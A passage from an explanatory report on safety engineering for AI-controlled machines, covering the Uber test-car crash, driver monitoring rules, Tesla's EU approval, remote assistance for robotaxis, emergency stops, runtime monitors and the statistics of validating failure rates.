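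| 3.9 | Predicts that this "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a bend |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a stationary bicycle, then as one travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
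| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly ahead, too late to steer around it, and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 63 km/h |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a marked crosswalk, although operators regularly encountered them on test drives.

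Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to recognise a real emergency and take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the suppression began. The alert came only a fifth of a second before the car hit the pedestrian. When the suppression ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact.

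The operator lost time while she was looking down. Once she looked up, she acted within about a second, well below the meta-analysis's average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover time falls within that range, so some attentive operators might also have responded too late to stop, though they would probably have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

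The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Earlier that evening she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor precautions against complacency as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, Uber had moved from two people in each car to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year through the checks it did make.

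Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept the Volvo braking on, put a second person in each car and installed a camera system that alerted operators within seconds if they looked away.

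### How a car checks its driver

Many Level 2 cars now monitor the driver. A camera, often with infrared light so that it works at night, tracks the driver's head, gaze and eyelids. Sensors in the steering wheel detect either touch or the small turning forces that hands produce. Turning-force sensors can miss hands resting lightly on the wheel, and drivers have fooled them by hanging weights on the rim. Cameras are harder to fool, but they can't tell whether a driver who is looking at a hazard intends to respond, as the Volvo experiment showed.

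If the driver looks away for too long, the car usually shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and finally slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It may then lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of that journey. The car needs to stop before the automation switches off, because switching it off at speed would leave nobody driving.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is watching the road and physically ready to intervene, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The manufacturer must also provide a way to lock out drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. The original version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and UN experts have since worked on extending the rules to hands-off driving and to manoeuvres the car starts by itself.

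UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways and has allowed it at up to 130 km/h since 2023. The driver may look away but must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. When the car requests a takeover, it must make the request more urgent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. Ten seconds is long compared with the average takeover time, but Lu's experiment suggests that some drivers would need most of it just to locate the cars around them.

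A UN regulation on automated driving systems, whose text went to the UN's forum for vehicle rules in mid-2026, would cover more kinds of road and vehicle. It includes approval tests, a safety case and rules for the "fallback user", the person to whom some of these systems may hand control. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes two of these rules in its summaries of the drafting documents. The car must continuously give the user enough information to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour, and must check where the user is looking.

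GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an amendment of 20 May to the second rule, which changed the wording on the user's gaze from "a" driving-relevant area to "the" driving-relevant area. Accompanying guidance divides that area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the situation, a user may have to look at more than one of them. This makes sense for a driver about to change lane, since a glance at the speedometer proves very little. The rule still tests only where drivers look and not what they have understood.

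### The dispute over Tesla's supervised system

On 15 December 2026, EU member states are due to vote on Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April under a procedure that allows exemptions for new technology, and other countries then recognised the approval. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets and motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, according to Dutch News' *Dutch are first in EU to approve Tesla’s FSD driver support tech* (2026).

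RDW based its type approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised on more than 18 months of testing. The Next Web (2026) reported that Tesla supplied data from 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations, and that drivers must pass a quiz before they first use the system. Cameras watch the driver. *Tesla's FSD lands in Europe via the Netherlands* (newmobility.news, 2026) explains that the car warns a driver who looks away too long and shuts the system down if the driver ignores the warning. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it compared the system with recent Teslas without it and continues to monitor the system's performance on the road.

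The authority's central claim is that the system improves road safety if drivers use it correctly. An attentive driver with a capable assistant may well be safer than either alone, since each can catch some of the other's mistakes. But the vigilance research gives reason to doubt that drivers will stay attentive, especially if the system rarely errs. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British vehicle tester Thatcham Research, told WardsAuto that it is difficult to return to the task after long periods of reduced engagement and that the system can create a false sense of security.

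The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, is the most persistent critic. Its letter to the Dutch authority, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), objects to hands-off driving and to manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, and says the system appears to exceed even the planned extension of Regulation 171. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also criticises the process, in which a committee meeting behind closed doors could extend one country's approval to cities and rural roads across the EU. Although they disagree here, ETSC and the Netherlands jointly proposed the stricter gaze wording in the UN work on automated driving.

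Evidence from the United States supports some of these concerns, although most of it is about Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot from 2021 to 2024 and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the change had worked.

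In October 2025, NHTSA also began investigating reports that the newer supervised system had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes, and whether drivers had time to intervene. These investigations can't establish how safe the European version is, because it uses different software and monitors the driver more strictly than Autopilot did in many of the older crashes. But both versions rely on an attentive driver to catch errors.

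Tesla has made concessions. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved a change cutting how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, this lowers the maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55. In 2.72 seconds the car then covers 42 metres instead of 57, which gives a driver who has to take over more time before the car reaches a hazard. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring and dropped the words "Full Self-Driving", which critics said misled drivers. Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wanted further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

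Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, which had raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

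### Helping driverless cars from a distance

A driverless taxi has no fallback user inside, but its operator usually employs people who can help over a mobile connection. In remote assistance, a helper looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, while the car's system continues to steer and brake. If a lorry blocks the street, for example, the helper might confirm that the car may use the other lane to pass. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance and generally handles one car at a time.

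Remote helpers can be useful when a car has stopped and can't determine how to proceed, but they can't prevent most collisions. Waymo, the largest American operator, told a US senator in February 2026 that the typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, half a second passes before even an instant response can reach the car. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. A real helper would need several more seconds to understand the scene, so the car has to handle emergencies alone.

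A helper's advice can still cause harm. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, prompted a helper to say whether the school bus ahead had its warning signals on. According to a preliminary report by federal investigators, the helper wrongly answered no, and the car passed the stopped bus. A helper in this position has the same task as a person in the loop who approves an AI's output, and can make the same errors.

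How many cars one helper can serve depends on how often the cars need help. In 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, said that its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time and that it had about one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. If 20 cars each needed help 3 percent of the time, they would occupy one helper for 60 percent of the time, so a car that called would find the helper busy more than half the time. With 100 helpers for 2,000 such cars, the ratio is the same, but a car would almost never wait, because more than 100 cars would rarely need help at once.

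Waymo said it had about 70 helpers on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. With all the cars on the road, the helpers could keep up only if each car needed help less than 2.3 percent of the time.

These calculations assume that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption can fail, as it does when an alarm and an AI share a sensor. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars asked helpers to confirm that it was safe to cross, the requests piled up, and stationary cars added to the congestion. An operator therefore has to plan for the worst hour as well as the average one, and its cars need a safe place to wait when nobody answers.

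Whether remote assistance counts as human control depends on the hazard. A remote assistant who can approve a route or order a car to stay put has some control, but cannot take over in time to save a pedestrian who steps into the road. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous vehicles requires a "technical supervisor" who can remotely deactivate a car and authorise manoeuvres the car proposes, but who need not watch it continuously. The new UN regulation leaves remote assistance largely open. GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the topics the drafters postponed, although draft guidance would let manufacturers use remote intervention to follow police instructions.

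## Stop functions, safe states and automatic limits

The stop button, the simplest protective device, relies on a person to press it. Hazards that develop too fast for anyone to intervene need devices that detect danger and respond automatically.

### Stop buttons

Machinery standards allow two kinds of emergency stop, category 0 and category 1, according to the electrical equipment maker Eaton and the sensor maker Leuze. Eaton says a category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to a halt. In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the motors slow the machine down, and goes off only when it has stopped.

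Cutting power immediately can be less safe than a controlled stop, which uses power to bring the machine to a halt. A heavy saw blade may spin for longer if it coasts than if its motor brakes it, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed would drop its load. A controlled stop also protects equipment. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of computer-controlled milling machines, which often slow under power to avoid damaging the workpiece or the cutting tool.

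The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, requires the emergency stop to work at all times and in every operating mode. The emergency stop must stay engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it may only permit a restart, not cause one. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. The emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

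If a robot arm's stop button relies on the AI to plan the stop, the designer cannot guarantee that the arm will stop. A fault that makes the arm swing wildly, such as a frozen program or a wrong estimate of the arm's position, could also delay the stop or make it fail. The button should act on a separate safety circuit that can cut the motors' power whatever the AI is doing. A controlled stop needs more care because something has to manage the braking. The designer can leave that to the motor drives and add a timer that cuts the power if the arm is still moving after, say, one second.

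### How far away a safeguard must be

Designers of robot cells often put a light curtain, a row of infrared beams, across the entrance. Breaking a beam stops the robot, even if the person entering has not noticed any danger. The curtain must be far enough from the robot that the arm stops before the person can reach it.

The traditional formula for this distance is S = K × T + C. K is the person's approach speed, T is the time the whole system takes to stop the hazard, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before the curtain reacts. For a person approaching at 1,600 mm per second and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds:

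S = 1,600 × 0.5 + C = 800 mm + C

The current edition of the standard (ISO 13855), ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), keeps the first part but splits the allowance in two. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z, where D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance and Z covers such things as measurement error and weakening brakes. The speed, K, is 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 for hands and arms. The higher speed would give 1,000 mm here, but designers may use 1,600 when the result at the higher speed exceeds 500 mm.

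T starts when the sensor reacts and ends when the danger has gone, so a slower safeguard needs more floor space. If the factory replaced the curtain with an AI camera that took 0.3 seconds longer, the robot would need another 480 mm of clearance. Designers who measure T must use the highest of ten measurements, so a low average response time would not reduce the clearance. Even ten measurements could miss a rare delay in the AI.

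The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards people. Suppose a mobile robot travelling at 1,000 mm per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.4 seconds to brake to a standstill. It travels 100 mm before braking and 200 mm while braking, which raises the required distance, before allowances, from 800 to 1,100 mm. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall. Someone running at 4,000 mm per second would cover 2,000 mm in the half-second the robot takes to stop.

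### When stopping is costly or dangerous

A robot arm is easy to put in a safe state because its brakes hold it still. Stopping it may lose the factory only a minute of production, so designers can have it stop whenever there is doubt.

Stopping a chemical process costs much more. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) discuss the transfer of compressed hydrogen to a ship. If leaked hydrogen reaches about 4 percent in air, the lowest concentration that can burn, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Because a shutdown is expensive and disruptive, the researchers designed an AI that forecasts how the gas will spread, to give operators a chance to act earlier. Restarting a plant can also be dangerous. In 2005, workers restarting a unit at a refinery in Texas City overfilled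 a distillation tower, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

An aircraft in flight has no immediate safe state, because it has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. A ventilator also lacks one, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes if it stops.

In automated driving, a "minimal-risk condition" is the least dangerous stable state a system can fall back to when it cannot or should not continue its task. An automated car might stop on the hard shoulder, or in its lane if there is no shoulder. Some risk remains, because another driver could hit the car.

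Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe three ways to respond to an AI fault. A fail-safe system goes to a minimal-risk condition, a fail-operational system switches to a backup that keeps working, and a fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, such as a car that slows down and leaves a larger gap. Their medical example of a fail-safe response is to halt treatment and alert a clinician. This suits a radiotherapy machine, but a ventilator needs a simple backup that keeps delivering breaths while staff respond to the alarm.

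### AI inside and outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, covers three relations between AI and safety functions:

- AI performs a safety function or part of one, as when a camera recognises a person and stops a robot.
- A safety function without AI protects people from equipment that an AI controls, as when a light curtain guards an AI-controlled robot.
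- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The light curtain is the easiest of these to justify because engineers can assess it under existing standards, some of which forbid AI in safety functions. An AI camera could do more than a simple curtain, such as tell a worker from a pallet, but then people's safety would depend on the AI being right.

The technical report also offers an example of a scheme for grading uses of AI. The right-hand column below adds illustrations.

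| Level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera that stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | Software that checks the stop system's sensors for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates the rule for stopping |
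| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller whose errors make the safety function act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A maintenance planner on an isolated computer |

A second scale grades the technology. Class I needs only existing functional safety standards, and class II needs extra methods. For class III, no adequate methods were known when ISO/IEC published the document. At level D, but not at level C, engineers may use any class with existing risk-reduction methods, and the AI may keep learning in service.

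Flehmig and colleagues classify their hydrogen forecaster as level D because a conventional shutdown works independently of it. But the forecaster is meant to reduce how often the shutdown has to act, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system must act. A falsely reassuring forecast could also lead operators to wait when they should close a valve. Level C therefore seems the better fit, although the shutdown would still work if the forecast were wrong.

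TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will. According to ISO/IEC's project description, Part 1 sets requirements for the same three relations and is for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's timetable. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described it as under development. Until the series is finished, a company that wants to put AI inside a safety function has little agreed guidance on what evidence would be enough.

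### Switching from the AI to a backup

Runtime assurance lets an AI control equipment while a simpler controller stands ready to take over. Suppose an AI drives a warehouse truck towards the edge of a loading dock:

1. The AI controller proposes a speed and direction.
2. A runtime monitor with its own sensor compares the distance to the edge with the distance the truck needs to stop.
3. If there is enough room, the AI's command goes to the motors.
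4. If not, a switching rule gives control to the backup, which does nothing but brake. Engineers have verified it on a fully loaded truck.
5. The truck stays under the backup's control until it has stopped and someone has checked why the switch happened.

The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for it to succeed. If the truck is moving at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 1 metre. But the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage. In the worst case, the AI accelerates at 1 metre per second squared throughout those 0.3 seconds. The truck then travels 0.65 metres and reaches 2.3 metres per second, from which it needs 1.32 metres to stop. With 0.1 metres for sensor error, the total is about 2.1 metres, which includes a recovery margin of 1.1 metres beyond the original braking distance.

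ISO/IEC also says, in general terms, that a monitor has to check that the system can still reach a safe state, because inertia can carry the system into danger even after the backup takes over.

Another approach is to leave the AI in control but limit its commands, for example by lowering the truck's maximum speed as it nears the edge. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits can restrict the AI so much that the equipment merely follows the limits, which defeats the purpose of using AI. Designers can also have several AI models vote on each decision. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, so ISO/IEC suggests using different teams, training data and sensors.

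### Missed hazards and needless interventions

On a wet floor, the truck might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, and the same calculation gives 3.4 metres instead of 2.1. A monitor that always used 2.1 metres would let the truck go over the edge when the floor is wet, while one that always used 3.4 metres would often stop it unnecessarily when the floor is dry. A sensor for wet floors would reduce the problem but add another part that can fail.

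How sensitive a monitor should be depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless shutdown. Suppose a chemical plant has one dangerous fault a year. At a sensitive setting, the monitor misses one fault in 100 and causes 12 needless shutdowns a year. At a relaxed setting, it misses one in 10 and causes one needless shutdown a year. The sensitive setting prevents 0.09 more accidents a year but causes 11 more shutdowns, so it is worthwhile if an accident is worse than about 122 needless shutdowns. This is easy to decide for a robot arm that restarts in a minute, but harder for a refinery, where every restart carries some risk of an accident.

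An automatic safeguard that intervenes needlessly can injure people directly, for example by braking a car sharply on a clear motorway. Needless interventions also give companies a reason to weaken the safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking in its test cars.

Better sensing can reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. If three sensors each give a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and the system acts only when at least two agree, it gives a false alarm about 0.03 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to missed hazards. This calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently, but fog, for example, can blind three cameras at once.

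Yang and Wang used a driving simulator to measure how often a monitor missed failures or raised false alarms when checking an AI that detected pedestrians. Whenever the AI classified something within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, the AI had to keep detecting it with more than 80 percent confidence in at least 90 percent of video frames. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the AI failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives.

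That is a promising detection rate, but 100 drives are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent of drives. If each alarm triggered an emergency stop, someone who made 1,000 such drives a year could face 36 needless stops. The results also don't show whether the car could have avoided a collision after a warning.

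### An AI that runs a distillation column

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI has helped run a distillation column for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady while making the best use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the AI and developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (Yokogawa, 2022). The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

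The AI learned by trial and error in a simulator. Engineers then examined its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain what it did or if the energy savings were unclear. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators spent the next six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. Only later did the AI act on its own under human supervision.

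In early 2022, the AI controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch below specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that, after almost a year of use, ENEOS Materials would officially adopt the AI. Steam consumption fell by about 40 percent compared with manual control, even though the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the year.

Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop dangerous operations) remain active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Conventional safety functions guard equipment that an AI controls, which is the second relation in ISO/IEC's list.

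Operators can also switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day test, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Apparently they were not sure they had the authority. They have since grown comfortable with the AI, but after four years they are likely to be out of practice at the manual adjustments they would have to resume, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

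Both detailed accounts come from the companies involved or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. They report no problems with the model, but do not report how often the limits or interlocks restrained it. One employee put the AI's reliability at 100 percent. Four years without reported problems suggest that the model is reliable in everyday operation, but they cannot rule out a rare dangerous failure, so the interlocks are still necessary.

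### What EU machinery law requires of AI

The EU's machinery regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software-testing company Solid Sands, says the regulation extends mandatory safety requirements to software and AI, which the directive covered only indirectly. The Commission must add further AI requirements by August 2028 because most of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery.

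The European Union sets three special requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available to the authorities for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

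A more general requirement is that neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A robot could therefore learn to grip better, but not to move faster near people. Designers must also take account of the principle that operators should not have to concentrate on monitoring for long periods, which would rule out some of the arrangements Bainbridge criticised.

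The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the special requirements cover a model that learns from data in the factory but never changes after sale. This matters because, according to the European Parliament, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. An AI camera that stops a robot could need this assessment, but if the robot is behind an ordinary light curtain and AI only plans its movements, the AI would not need it on these grounds. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep AI out of the safety function.

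### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A monitor can respond only to conditions that its designers chose to check. In both failures that Yang and Wang's monitor missed, the AI confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule covered how steadily the AI detected pedestrians, so the misclassification did not break the rule. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the AI must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue. In simulation, the simulator's data shows which figures are real pedestrians. On a road, the monitor would need another way to identify them, such as a heat-sensing camera.

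One answer to the objection is that designers have to foresee the harm but not every cause of it. The truck's monitor works whether the AI heads for the edge because of glare, a software fault or bad training data. Likewise, a rule that the car must keep clear of any solid object would have protected the pedestrian whom the AI mistook for a statue. But the car might also brake for a harmless cardboard box, which brings back the problem of needless interventions.

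Monitors can also check for inputs unlike the training data, which does not require predicting specific failures. ISO/IEC recommends considering this but says that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when there are many inputs. Such a monitor would probably not flag a pedestrian on a clear day, even if the AI misclassified them.

An automatic shutdown that measures the right quantity can still fail if its limit is wrong. A shutdown set to the limits in force at Milwaukee would not have closed the plant, because the measurements stayed within them. Designers who are unsure which hazards they have missed should therefore reduce the danger itself, for example by making a robot arm slower or weaker, or by keeping people out of its reach.

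## Showing that the AI component is safe enough

Safeguards outside an AI component reduce the harm its errors can do, but they rarely remove it. If a car's software can overlook a pedestrian without any monitor catching the mistake, pedestrians' safety depends on how often that happens. Engineers therefore set a limit on how often the AI component may fail, then collect evidence that it stays within the limit. Collecting the evidence is harder than setting the limit, because the limit for serious harms is so low that testing a single unit could take centuries.

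### From a tolerable rate of harm to a limit on the model

Suppose an aircraft has a system that warns the pilots when they taxi towards an area marked with a No Entry sign, using a neural network to detect the sign in images from a forward-facing camera. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the consequences of a missing alert to derive a limit on how often such a network may fail. The consequences are minor because the pilots also look out for signs, and US guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. Hardware faults and other causes use up part of this allowance, which leaves the network with a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

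The network examines 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each miss has probability *p* and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum, for *k* from 7 to 12, of

C(12, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *k*</sup>

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit for the network at 0.1, at which the system would fail about once in 20,000 operations. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore be good enough for a system that has to catch 9,998 signs out of 10,000.

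But successive images are not independent. They show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses it in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, a network that just meets the limit of 0.1 per image finds the sign in all 12 images or in none, and the system fails one time in ten, 500 times the system's limit. Pai acknowledges the dependence and argues that engineers can still assume independence when setting the requirement, provided they verify the system on realistic image sequences. That verification is essential because meeting the per-image limit does not ensure that the system is reliable enough.

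### Why test accuracy is not a failure rate

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of test examples that a model gets right. At ten images a second, a pedestrian detector that is 99.9 percent accurate would still get 36 images wrong every hour. The car can ignore scattered errors by comparing neighbouring images, but if all 36 came in a row, it would fail to detect a pedestrian for 3.6 seconds.

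Accuracy also gives the same weight to missing a child in the road as to missing someone on a distant balcony, so a new version of a model can be more accurate but more dangerous than the previous one.

The result also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the detector makes errors in 0.1 percent of daytime images and 10 percent of night images. If 1 percent of the test images were taken at night, the overall error rate is about 0.2 percent. The same detector in a taxi that does 30 percent of its driving at night would have an error rate of about 3.1 percent, roughly 15 times as high.

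Even a simple measure, such as the miss rate per image, takes a lot of data to estimate well. For the sign detector, Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to be 99.9 percent confident that the measured rate is within 0.012 of the true one. Hundreds of images from a video of one approach to one sign provide much less evidence than images from hundreds of separate approaches.

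### The rule of three

Engineers can measure a failure rate directly by running the whole system and counting failures. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p* this is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. So if *n* trials produce no failures, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

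The same reasoning works for hours or miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the general formula is in an annex to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. The required distance is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck.

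The boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for continuous use is one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show that a system meets this limit, the test must run for 3 million hours without a failure, which would take one machine 342 years or 1,000 machines about four months. Aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours, which would require 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

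Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known calculation for cars in 2016. The United States had about one road death per 92 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

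A good system can fail such a test. One that is twice as safe as the limit has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. After a failure, the engineers cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because that gives a bad system extra chances to pass. They can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then the test needs about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

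The rule also holds only if the test conditions match those in service and the system stays the same throughout. Three million hours without incident on dry motorways are weak evidence that a system is safe on city streets in the rain.

### Shortening the test

One way to shorten the test is to count an event that is more common than the harm itself. Suppose a car is allowed to cause at most one collision per million hours by braking needlessly, and one needless braking in 100 leads to a collision. The car may then brake needlessly at most once per 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without needless braking are enough to show that it meets this limit. Less severe crashes can stand in for deaths in a similar way. The weakness of this method is that the ratio between the common event and the harm may differ between systems. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper but fails to detect people in dark clothing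 would have few minor crashes for each death.

Engineers can also test the dangerous situation separately. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 10,000 hours and the car fails to stop one time in 100, the result is one collision in a million hours. By the rule of three, 300 such encounters without a failure would support the one-in-100 figure. The engineers still need evidence for how often the situation arises. If each of the two estimates has 95 percent confidence, the combined result may have only 90 percent. The 300 encounters must also be as varied as real ones.

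Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed even further. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 car, which drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the sensors' misses are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Engineers who tested only whether the car braked, without using data on each sensor, would need about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as many.

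The saving depends on the assumption that the camera and lidar fail independently. If spray from a lorry blinds both in one encounter out of 10,000, that cause alone makes the car fail nine times as often as the calculation predicts. The 1,000 test encounters also have a 90 percent chance of never including it. Engineers therefore have to look deliberately for shared causes of failure.

Evidence from an earlier model of the same product can shorten the test too. Bayesian methods use it to form a prior estimate, then update that estimate with new results. Betschinske and colleagues warn that no standard method exists for deciding how much the earlier evidence should count, and that small changes to software can greatly alter its behaviour. A company can also shorten the test by accepting less confidence in the result. An example in ISO 21448 uses 67 percent, which cuts the distance by almost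 two-thirds, but a system exactly at the limit would then pass one time in three.

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of shortening road tests, found serious shortcomings in all of them, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. The ratings are their own judgment, and the car-parts maker Continental funded the work, but the examples above are consistent with their conclusion. Each method replaces some of the driving with an assumption that needs its own evidence.

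### Scenario tests and simulation

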